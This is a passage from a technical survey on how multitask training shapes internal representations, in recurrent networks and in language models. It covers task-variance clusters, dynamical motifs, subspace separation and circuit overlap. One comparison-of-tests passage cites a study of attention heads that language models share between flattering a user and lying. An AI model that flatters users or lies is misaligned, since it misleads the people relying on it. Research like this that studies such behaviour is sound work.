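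Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, an angle task produced a curved sheet, and a compass-direction task produced separate clusters. Linear readouts could still recover the coordinates from most of these networks, so most contained the relevant information. This isn't surprising for the distance task, since the distances between all pairs of cities determine the whole map, apart from rotations and reflections.

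Park compared networks using a measure called CKA. It scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the pattern of similarities between cities in one network matches the pattern in another. Networks trained on more than one task can resemble each other just because they share a task, so Park averaged only over pairs with no tasks in common. Average similarity rose sharply from one task to two. In layers 4 to 6, it levelled off near 0.85 for two and three tasks, while in layer 3 it was still rising.

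This is the most direct support for the multitask scaling hypothesis in these studies, because the networks shared a world but no tasks. The single-task networks were accurate at their own tasks, so their differences don't simply reflect a failure to learn. The exception was the line-crossing task, which networks couldn't learn alone but learned alongside any other task, and Park left it out of the averages. When a network learned all seven tasks, the world map became visible in the directions along which its activations varied most, even without a readout fitted to the coordinates.

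The levelling off is harder to interpret. Seven tasks allow at most three in each of two non-overlapping sets, so the experiment couldn't show what happens with more tasks per set. A score of 0.85 also doesn't mean that the networks are 85% the same. Yamins and Nayebi show that CKA can change when a network duplicates or rescales features, even if its computation stays the same. Only scores close to 1 guarantee a close linear match. Park also used a single network design, so the result doesn't show whether different designs would converge.

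### When a clean map doesn't absorb new cities

In 2025, Kumar, Clune and colleagues warned that a network can perform well even if its representation is badly organised. The representation may be fractured, with separate parts of the network handling what should be one concept, or entangled, so that changing one concept disturbs others. The driving example shows this on a small scale, with faulty detectors producing correct decisions.

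Park tested whether all the tasks in the seven-task network used the same map. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and continued training the network on examples that included them. If the tasks shared a map, learning the cities' locations through one task should have let the network use them in the other six. Training on the angle task improved the network's answers about Atlantis in every task, but training on the distance task taught it to use the new cities only for distances.

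He then trained on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two members. Pairs that included the distance task often did worse. To see where the network had placed the new Atlantis cities, he fitted a linear readout on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to them. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the training pair included distance as when it didn't. A network that saw Atlantis from the start of training placed its cities as accurately as any others, so the location itself wasn't the problem.

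So a task can depend on exactly the same hidden variables as the others and still fail to update the shared map. Networks trained only on the distance task also resembled the other single-task networks least, but Park stresses that this is a correlation and doesn't identify the cause. Only one of the seven tasks behaved this way, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are.

This result contradicts what a researcher might reasonably have concluded from the seven-task network's clean map, which is that every task reads from the map and any new city would appear on it. Park suggests that the distance task stored the new cities in directions that the readout didn't examine. The single-task networks had already shown that this was possible, since they differed greatly in directions unrelated to the coordinates. A successful readout therefore shows that a variable is present but doesn't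 rule out a second, separate record of it in the network.

The objection is weaker against the tests that fit a readout in one region and apply it in another. Such a readout would fail in the new region if the network used unrelated codes for different parts of the hidden space. Vafidis and colleagues found that theirs was accurate in the untrained quarter of the plane, which rules out severe fracturing of those two variables, at least in the activations they examined. Their result doesn't rule out the problem with Atlantis, which appeared only when the network had to learn something new.

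All these tests also require researchers to know the hidden variables in advance. Park could compare each network with a real map, and Johnston and Fusi chose their five variables themselves. In a language model, researchers can run the same tests for variables they think of, such as location or date, but they can't check for fractures in concepts they haven't identified.

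## Recurrent networks trained on batteries of cognitive tasks

In most of the experiments on shared hidden variables, every task applied to every input. Neuroscientists have studied the other common arrangement, in which one network learns many tasks and a cue specifies which one to perform. The tasks come from laboratory experiments on animals. In one, a monkey sees a brief flash, waits, and then looks towards where the flash appeared.

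Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks to study how tasks share neurons, which is hard to do in a brain. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex take part in many kinds of behaviour, but each task might use its own group of neurons, or all tasks might use all of them. Training an animal takes so long that most experiments record neurons during a single task, and brain scans of people doing many tasks can't resolve individual neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron during every task, then silence some of them and see which tasks fail.

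### Clusters of neurons for shared steps

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, typically with 256 neurons, on 20 tasks. Each network received a signal to wait or respond, the directions of one or two stimuli in two channels (comparable to motion and colour), and 20 rule inputs, of which one was on. Its output was a direction. Some tasks required a response towards the stimulus, in the opposite direction, or only after a delay. Others required the network to choose the stronger of two stimuli or decide whether two stimuli matched.

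To see which tasks each neuron was involved in, the researchers calculated how much its activation varied across the stimuli of each task, a measure called task variance. A neuron with zero task variance for a task carries no information about that task's stimuli. Each neuron had 20 scores, one per task, and neurons with similar scores formed about 15 clusters.

The researchers then silenced the clusters one at a time. Silencing one cluster mainly hurt performance on tasks that required responding in the opposite direction. Two others mattered for decisions about stimuli in the first or the second channel. Another was used to compare two stimuli, whether they appeared together or were separated by a delay. So the clusters corresponded to steps that several tasks share, not to individual tasks.

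For some tasks, the clusters led to a circuit diagram. In two of the tasks, both channels contain stimuli, and the rule input determines which channel the network should ignore. In one network, one group of neurons responded mainly when channel 1 mattered, a second when channel 2 mattered, and a third in both cases. The rule input for each channel suppressed the other channel's group. The first two groups also inhibited each other, and both excited the third, which drove the response. As the diagram predicts, silencing the first group ruined performance on the channel 1 task and left the other decision tasks intact, whereas silencing the third group impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

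The rule inputs could even be added and subtracted. The network could respond in the opposite direction after a delay without the rule input for that task, if it received this combination of three others:

opposite + (delayed − immediate)

The same trick failed for a family of tasks about matching stimuli.

Yang and colleagues compared 256 networks and found that whether a network formed clusters depended most on its activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its activation. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus (a smoothed ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1) or a version of tanh cut off at zero had only two, the fewest the method could return. The comparison is flawed because no plain recurrent network with either kind of tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the tanh networks in it all had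 a more complicated design.

The training method also affected how tasks shared neurons. Yang and colleagues trained some networks on seven tasks in sequence. With ordinary training, the neurons again split into three groups for the two channel-selection tasks. When they used a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks, most neurons took part about equally in both. Recordings from a monkey doing similar tasks looked more like the networks trained with the protective method.

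### One memory for several tasks

Clusters show where a step happens but not how the network carries it out. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the mechanism in networks trained on up to 15 similar tasks. They treated a network's activations as a single state that moves over time. Leaving out noise, it moves according to

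τ dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + Uu + b)

Here h is the state, u is the input, σ is the activation function and τ sets how fast the state changes. Training determines W, U and b. Within one period of a task, such as the delay, the input stays constant. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states where the right-hand side is zero, so h stops changing. Some fixed points attract nearby states and others repel them. Together, the fixed points outline what the network does without describing every neuron.

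The first network learned one task, in which it had to remember a direction through a delay and then respond in that direction. Nothing in the input indicates the direction during the delay, so the network has to hold it in its own activity, which it does with a ring of fixed points. A stimulus at 90 degrees leaves the state at one place on the ring and a stimulus at 180 degrees leaves it at another, and the state stays there until the delay ends. During the delay, the ring lies in dimensions of the network's activity that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into dimensions that do, and the network responds in the remembered direction.

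In a second task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite the stimulus. A network trained on both tasks used one ring rather than two. While the stimulus was present, the rule input steered the network's state to a different place for each task. For a stimulus at 90 degrees, the state ended up at the 90-degree position in the first task and the 270-degree position in the second. From then on, both tasks used the same ring, which stored the direction of the response.

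Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns of activity dynamical motifs. Networks trained on 15 tasks used the same ring for several tasks that required memory of a direction. They used the same pair of fixed points, one for each category, for two other tasks that required only the stimulus's category. The multitask networks of Vafidis and colleagues developed a similar shared memory, shaped like a two-dimensional sheet.

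To test whether two tasks share a motif, the researchers changed one task's rule input into the other's in small steps and tracked the relevant fixed point. If the fixed point moved smoothly, they concluded that the tasks shared a motif. If it jumped, the tasks probably used different motifs, but this is weaker evidence because the fixed point might have moved smoothly along another path between the two inputs.

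Shared motifs can make the explanation of a whole network much shorter. Suppose a set of tasks combines four ways of processing a stimulus with three ways of remembering the result. There are 12 possible tasks but only seven motifs to explain, plus how each rule input selects among them.

A learning experiment supports this picture. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons on two tasks, one requiring opposite responses and one requiring memory. They then trained only the 256 weights from a new rule input on the opposite-direction memory task. These networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had learned only same-direction tasks were slower and less reliable because they had to develop the missing motif.

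Driscoll and colleagues also trained two-task networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise, and these still shared motifs. This suggests that a neuron can serve several tasks because they need the same computation, not because the network has too few neurons. Such a neuron may be fairly easy to explain once researchers know the motif.

The ring also appeared in networks trained on one, two and 15 tasks, so the one-task network was a useful guide to those trained on more. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated datasets for testing models of neural activity, includes the 15-task set and describes its shared structures as a starting point for interpretation.

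But the motifs leave much unexplained. Three of the 15 tasks had at least one period with a motif of its own, which makes the explanation longer. The 15-task networks also had anywhere from several to hundreds of other fixed points at a time, and the researchers often analysed only the fixed point closest to the network's state.

### Three levels of separation

Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but along directions that each mix many neurons. They suggest that motifs that could interfere with each other end up at right angles, and that this produces specialised neurons when activations can't be negative. Two patterns of activation, a and b, are at right angles if

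a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0

If two patterns at right angles have no negative activations, the product of each neuron's two activations must be zero, so no neuron can be active in both patterns. Negative activations allow the products to cancel, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles although both neurons are active in both patterns. This may not be the whole explanation, because the networks with tanh cut off at zero also had no negative activations, yet they formed few clusters.

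Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether tasks that share neurons can still be separated. They trained plain recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 of these tasks, using either softplus or tanh. Both kinds learned every task to more than 95% accuracy, which avoids the flaw in the 2019 comparison. They then looked for separation at three levels:

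- Neurons. Each task depends on its own set of neurons.
- Rotated subspaces. Each task depends on its own set of directions, and the directions are at right angles to each other.
- Linear subspaces. Each task again has its own directions, but these don't have to be at right angles. Finding them may require stretching and skewing the activation space, within limits.

The levels are nested, since tasks that occupy separate neurons also occupy separate rotated subspaces, and rotated subspaces are a special case of linear ones. At each level, the test for two tasks works as follows:

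1. Learn a transformation of the activations that puts enough information for task A in one block of coordinates and enough for task B in another. A third block holds everything else.
2. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, transform its activations, set block A to zero and transform them back.
3. Measure how much accuracy falls on each task.
4. Repeat with block B.

The double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. Saha and colleagues also trained ten networks on a separate pair of tasks, reporting either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. These show how the score works:

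| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended drops are 3.6 and 2.6. The score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing is right half the time, so even perfect separation would normally score no more than about 0.37. Scores from tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable.

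For the 11-task networks, Saha and colleagues report the following scores for two unrelated tasks, responding in the opposite direction and choosing the stronger of two stimuli:

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's two tasks were partly separable along directions other than individual neurons, as in the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees. A researcher who silenced individual neurons would therefore conclude that the tasks were entangled, and a more thorough search for the best set of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. The softplus network's score should not fall from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with linear maps, because every rotation is also an allowed linear map. The search probably missed the best map, so the tanh network's tasks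 may be more separable than its score of 0.47 indicates.

The controls make it unlikely that the transformation is simply flexible enough to separate anything. In the motion and colour networks, random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and transformations learned from shuffled answers scored 0.01. In the 11-task networks, the method also failed on tasks that share a computation. It could not separate choosing the stronger stimulus from making the same choice with a delay or with a second channel to ignore. The highest score for either pair was about 0.05, even with the best linear map. This fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that similar tasks reuse the same motifs.

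In the motion and colour networks, a linear readout along a single direction explained 77% of the variation in the motion signal, and another explained 76% for colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An accurate readout therefore does not show that the network relies on that direction. Making one task fail while the other survived required removing a subspace of about 15 dimensions. Removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the remainder evidently supports both.

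Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, though the evidence is weaker. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, they looked for one subspace for grammar and another for meaning. They tested each by checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in that subspace shared its grammatical template or its meaning. Their score for grammar is the proportion by which the meaning subspace does worse than the grammar subspace at finding sentences with the same template. It was 0.33 when the subspaces were limited to separate neurons, 0.85 after rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. For meaning, the scores were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66. Most of the vision models they tested, but not the ResNet family, separated an image's content from its style in a similar way. These tests show what information each subspace contains, but not whether the model could lose one ability and keep the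 other. Grammar and meaning are also properties of text rather than tasks the model was trained on separately.

### When a cue produces specialised neurons

Most of the studies of task batteries keep the number of tasks fixed. Johnston and Fusi (2024) varied it from 1 to 20 in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*. Their networks had a single hidden layer and were not recurrent. Each input had three relevant properties, four irrelevant ones and a cue for one of two contexts. Every task applied to every input, but the correct rule for each task could change with the context.

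When each property had its own direction in the input, some neurons became active in only one context, whether the network learned one task or many. When each input neuron instead responded to a particular combination of properties, no such neurons appeared, regardless of the number of tasks. With these mixed inputs, networks that learned few tasks had no special structure for context, but networks that learned enough tasks represented the two contexts in separate subspaces.

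Johnston and Fusi explain the effect of extra tasks by counting alternative solutions. Suppose the network sorts fruit by size and ripeness, and the context is whether someone will eat it today or tomorrow. The output can only make a straight cut through the hidden activations, so the network may have to split the inputs into two groups and handle each with different neurons. The table shows which splits work for three tasks:

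| Accept today | Accept tomorrow | Split by size | Split by ripeness | Split by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fruit | Ripe fruit | Works | Works | Works |
| Large fruit | Small fruit | Works | Fails | Works |
| Ripe fruit | Unripe fruit | Fails | Works | Works |

In the second task, a split by ripeness fails because the network must still sort ripe fruit by opposite size rules on the two days, which no straight cut can do. A network that learns only the first task can use any of the three splits, but one that learns all three tasks can use only the split by context. Learning more tasks therefore eliminates other solutions and leaves the one that is easiest to describe, which is consistent with the second prediction of this topic.

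The argument applies to inputs that represent the properties separately. If the input already mixes them, a linear boundary can give the right answers without separate subspaces for the properties. Johnston and Fusi think that the separate subspaces in this case come from the structure of the answers, which a network with more tasks has to reproduce more fully.

Networks with separate parts for each context learned new contexts faster than unstructured networks when these were related to the old ones, but more slowly when they were unrelated. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), a later version of the work, again finds that specialised groups of neurons appear only with low-dimensional inputs.

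Even when a network learns only two tasks, its initial weights can determine how it represents them. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* compared networks that learned two context-dependent tasks from large or small initial weights. The hidden layer mostly kept the structure of its input when the weights started large, but when they started small, neurons represented the property relevant to the current task and suppressed the other. The distribution of the training data also matters. According to *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), whether neurons specialise in one variable or mix several depends on whether the value of one variable restricts the range of another.

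### What researchers knew in advance

These results don't show how interpretability changes as a recurrent network learns more tasks. Driscoll and colleagues studied networks trained on one, two and 15 tasks, but didn't measure how the number or clarity of motifs changed as the number of tasks grew. Saha and colleagues always used 11 tasks in their main experiment. They tested three of the 55 possible pairs of tasks, and it is unknown whether their method can separate more than two tasks at once. Most of the networks also had only 128 or 256 neurons, so even 20 tasks left about a dozen neurons per task.

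The tasks make it likely that networks will reuse motifs, because neuroscientists built them from a short list of steps, such as remembering, comparing and reversing a direction. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks' modular organisation reflects this shared structure. A battery of unrelated tasks, such as parities of different bits, might produce no shared motifs.

All these methods also rely on labels. Task variance requires trials sorted by task, and the search for subspaces requires the correct answers for both tasks. Fixed points are easiest to use when the input stays constant, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that their analysis may not capture tasks with continuously changing inputs. A language model receives a new token at every step, and its tasks aren't labeled.

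## How far tasks share neurons and circuits inside language models

To compare two tasks inside a language model, researchers write a set of test prompts for each task. They find the parts of the model that matter for each set, then count the parts that matter for both.

### Finding the neurons a task uses

Most of these studies use pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". To check whether a neuron matters, researchers use activation patching, which means running the model on the first prompt but giving that neuron the activation it had on the second. If this makes "is" more likely, the neuron helps signal that the subject is plural.

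Patching takes a separate run for each neuron, and large models have more than a million. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by giving each neuron the score

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to "keys" and "key" and this difference affects the answer. Researchers add up each neuron's scores over many pairs, keep the highest-scoring neurons for each task, and compare these sets across tasks.

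If two sets of K neurons have S in common, the shared fraction is S/K. Many studies instead report the Jaccard index, S/(2K − S), which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 with 20 in common have a shared fraction of 20% but a Jaccard index of 11%.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a model with 100,000 should share about ten neurons, because each neuron in the first set has a 1% chance of being in the second. That overlap is 1% of each set and gives a Jaccard index of about 0.5%.

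The overlap between real tasks easily exceeds this baseline, sometimes for uninteresting reasons. Important neurons often cluster in particular layers. If 40% of each set came from the same one of 24 equal layers and the choice was otherwise random, the expected shared fraction would be 4.2%, even for two unrelated tasks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore also uses a baseline that accounts for layers. Some neurons may also matter for almost any prompt, because every task requires the model to read words and produce an answer.

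### Forty-six tasks in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The study compared the 0.1% of neurons most important for each task. Two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, which means they shared roughly 23% of these neurons. For tasks in different domains the index was 3.0%, or roughly 6% shared, where chance would give 0.1%. Even very different tasks share some important neurons, but most of their top neurons differ.

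They then ran the models on one task while giving another task's top neurons misleading activations, taken from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. The separation weakened as Han and colleagues included more neurons:

| Neurons taken per task | Jaccard index by chance | Same domain | Different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
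|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0% | 16.6% |

The accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the six models. Tasks therefore look separable when researchers disturb only the neurons that matter most, but much less so when they try to disable a task more thoroughly. Some of the damage in the last row may not come from entanglement, since disturbing any 5% of a model's neurons could hurt its performance.

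Similar wording probably explains part of the neuron overlap between tasks in the same domain. Tasks within a domain tend to be worded alike, and seven of the nine physical tasks used the same prompt layout. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, the groups matched their four domains with an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping the prompts by meaning gave an agreement of at most 0.39. After they controlled for the best measure of meaning, two tasks from the same domain still overlapped more than other pairs, but by only 0.14 standard deviations.

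### Fourteen tasks in early training

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, tracked the overlap between the neurons used for different tasks from the first step of training. They trained Pythia-410M, which has 98,304 neurons, on a broad collection of ordinary text and tested it on 14 tasks at every step. Eight tasks concerned language, four physical reasoning and two social reasoning. The model was not trained on these tasks, so 14 is not the number of tasks it was learning. For each task, Li and Li kept the top 983 neurons, or 1%.

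The strongest sharing was between two grammar tasks. Both required a noun to agree with a word such as "this" or "these", but one used regular plurals (boy, boys) and the other irregular ones (axis, axes). Their shared fraction was 15.3% before training and stayed between 13% and 16% until step 17. It jumped at step 19, moved between 24% and 44% for most of the next 60 steps, and rose above 53% after a second jump at step 80. A second training run jumped at similar points. Each step covered about two million pieces of text, so this pattern of sharing formed very early in training.

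Individual neurons entered and left the shared set even while the overlap was high. Of the 2,303 neurons that were ever in it, only 165 were there at both step 24 and step 80. Another 1,124 entered or left at least three times.

Li and Li used a baseline of 4.2% instead of the 1% expected by chance. The baseline is the average overlap at step 1 between each of the two tasks and a third task, which puts an adjective before the noun ("this bad dish"). The overlap between the first two tasks rose from 3.3 times the baseline at step 1 to 12.7 times at step 85.

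Between 39% and 45% of the top neurons for the regular and irregular tasks were in the model's first layer, but the adjective task had none there. The design of the prompts may explain this. Attribution patching measured activations at the last word before the answer. In the regular and irregular tasks that word is "this" or "these", which differs between the paired prompts, but in the adjective task it is the adjective, which is the same in both. Neurons in Pythia's first layer respond only to the current word, so their scores on the adjective task have to be zero. Li and Li don't consider this explanation. One of their tests may be evidence against it, because some top neurons were still in the first layer after they inserted a random word before the noun. The explanation could still hold if the inserted words differed between the paired prompts.

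The same explanation would account for the overlap before training, because two tasks that swap the same words change the activations of the same neurons even when the weights are random. Whatever the cause, an untrained network showed 15 times the overlap expected by chance, so an untrained copy of a model is a more useful baseline than random sets of neurons.

The model made little progress on physical and social reasoning during this period. The physical tasks shared no more neurons with each other than with tasks from other domains, except for a brief rise in the overlap between two of them. Han and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that fails almost all their reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't distinguish the three kinds of reasoning. Li and Li suggest that tasks start to share neurons beyond the baseline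 only while the model is learning them. Their evidence comes from two runs of one model and mostly concerns a single grammatical construction.

### Shared heads and shared blocks

Earlier studies compared larger parts of the model. A transformer alternates between attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons, called MLP blocks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium used for two tasks. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to name the recipient, Matthew. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name one object's colour. Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 mattered for both.

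In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copy a word from the prompt into the answer. In the names task, inhibition heads also steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. These heads were active in the colours task too, but they didn't single out the wrong colours, and the model got only 49.6% of answers right. Merullo and colleagues made the three inhibition heads, and one head that directly lowers the score of words it attends to, attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit in the names task. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the model could not have done this unaided. But the experiment is good evidence that the heads can do the same job in both tasks.

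Later studies found that tasks often share large parts of their circuits even when they have no job in common. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. Each circuit was the smallest set of connections their method found that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.11, and the highest was 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to.

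Every MLP block was part of every circuit. The connections common to all ten circuits ran mostly between these blocks and spanned the whole depth of the model, so they weren't limited to early processing of the input. Excluding these shared connections shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The median faithfulness was 0.11 when both tasks tested grammar or vocabulary, 0.14 when both needed reasoning or knowledge, and 0.05 or less when the tasks came from different groups. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated the grammar and vocabulary tasks from the rest, but grouping them by how much their circuits overlapped did not. Two circuits can therefore have similar functions without sharing many parts.

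Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. They used six tasks and five models, and compared circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons:

| | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
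| Share of one prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between tasks, and even those for addition and school science questions overlapped heavily. So sharing many heads or blocks is weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues' main evidence is their intervention. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied so much between prompts that no fixed set of neurons described the whole task.

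The measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find the heads and blocks for the same task, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the overlap that one of the methods found between different tasks.

### The same task in other languages and formats

If tasks share circuits because they need the same computation, sharing should be strongest when a model does the same thing with different words. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and five families of models. The models partly shared circuits across languages, especially when the languages required the same visible change to the verb, and it mattered less whether the languages belonged to the same broad class.

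*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared versions of GPT-2 trained on different mixtures of languages. The middle layers were mostly shared across languages, while the early and late layers were more specific to one language. This was also true of a model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so the sharing doesn't depend on English dominating the data.

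Arithmetic shows a similar pattern across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identified the neurons that matter for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. The overlap among all three sets was highest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as more were included. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so this fall suggests the most important neurons serve all three formats and the less important ones are more specialised. According to *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), circuit sharing also helps predict whether a model's arithmetic will carry over between digits and words.

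### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons almost completely reproduced its preference for the right verb, and removing those neurons almost completely eliminated the preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy. These experiments tested many researchers' assumption that single neurons in language models respond to too many unrelated things to explain a model's behavior, which is one reason those researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

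Earlier comparisons measured the output of each MLP block instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Circuits built from these outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neuron activations. Arora and colleagues think this is because features tend to align with neurons but not with the axes of the residual stream, which receives the outputs. A better attribution method closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

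They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with clear automatic labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

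These results show that neurons in a general model are sometimes readable, and that researchers should try interpreting them before training a sparse autoencoder. But a neuron in a small circuit can still have other functions. One neuron that helped produce "Austin" was labeled "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston. The agreement test also used sentences from only four simple templates, and a crowded network can look uncrowded on such a narrow range of inputs. Arora and colleagues add that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

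### Telling reuse from entanglement

A part that matters for two tasks may do the same job in both, as the mover heads do, or it may do two unrelated jobs, each of which needs its own explanation. Counting shared parts can't distinguish these cases, and neither can simply ablating the part, since both tasks suffer either way. More specific tests can:

| Test | If the part does one job for both tasks | If it does two unrelated jobs |
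|---|---|---|
| Change the part's behaviour in one task as the other task's circuit suggests | The answer changes as predicted | The prediction fails |
| Compare the directions the part writes to in each task | The directions are similar | The directions differ |
| Remove only the directions that one task uses | Both tasks fail | The other task survives |

Merullo and colleagues used the first test. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* combines the second with patching. It counts an attention head as shared between flattering a user and lying only if the head is among the most important for both, on prompts with different content, and writes in similar directions for both. Saha and colleagues applied the third test to recurrent networks.

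Researchers also need to check unrelated tasks, because a component that every task needs would look like reuse in any comparison of two. Even when two tasks do share a component, the reason may only be that their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found components that worked in two versions of a task, but both versions had yes-or-no answers. The components might weigh the evidence or just turn a conclusion into "yes" or "no". Using different answer formats for the two tasks would help distinguish these possibilities.

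Reusing neurons across tasks doesn't always help. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) tested models that had learned one language and then another. It reports that some attention neurons drew on text in the first language, which helped when the two languages were similar and caused errors when they were very different.

### The missing narrow model

None of these studies compares a general model with the same model trained on fewer tasks. If two tasks share 6% of their top neurons, we don't know whether they would share 2% or 20% in a model that had learned only those two. With fewer tasks, the model would have more room to keep them separate, but training might also put less pressure on it to do so.

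Han and colleagues hypothesize that separate neurons reduce interference when a model needs several abilities at once. Predicting the end of a detective story, for example, can require logic, an understanding of people's motives and some physics. Training on a broad mixture would then make a model's structure more orderly. Li and Li object that some of the separation is present before training. GPT-2's weaker separation doesn't show whether the hypothesis is right, because GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models and learned from different data.

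A direct test would train two models of the same size and design, one on a broad mixture of text and the other on the same mixture without one kind of text, such as code. Both would see equal amounts of text for the remaining tasks. Researchers could then compare how much those tasks overlap in each model, using untrained copies as the baseline. But removing a task from ordinary text is difficult, since arithmetic and logic also appear in recipes, news reports and novels.

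## Scaling studies and the difference between more tasks and a bigger model

Removing one kind of task from a language model's training text is hard, but comparing models of different sizes is easy because developers often release them in families. A bigger model has more neurons and dimensions, which should relieve crowding, but it also learns to do more, which should make crowding worse. The net effect depends on whether the model's size or the number of tasks it learns grows faster.

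### How many skills a bigger model learns

Michaud and colleagues designed the multitask parity problem to test an idea about this, the quantization hypothesis. It makes three claims:

- Models learn separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered sequence. A model has either learned a given skill or it hasn't.
- Models learn the most useful skills first, so a bigger model has a smaller model's skills plus some rarer ones.
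- The usefulness of skills follows a power law. The kth most common skill helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1).

Suppose a model has learned the n most common skills, and each missing skill adds the same loss whenever an example needs it. The avoidable loss then depends on how often examples need the missing skills, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes C weights, a model with N weights can learn about

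n ≈ N/C

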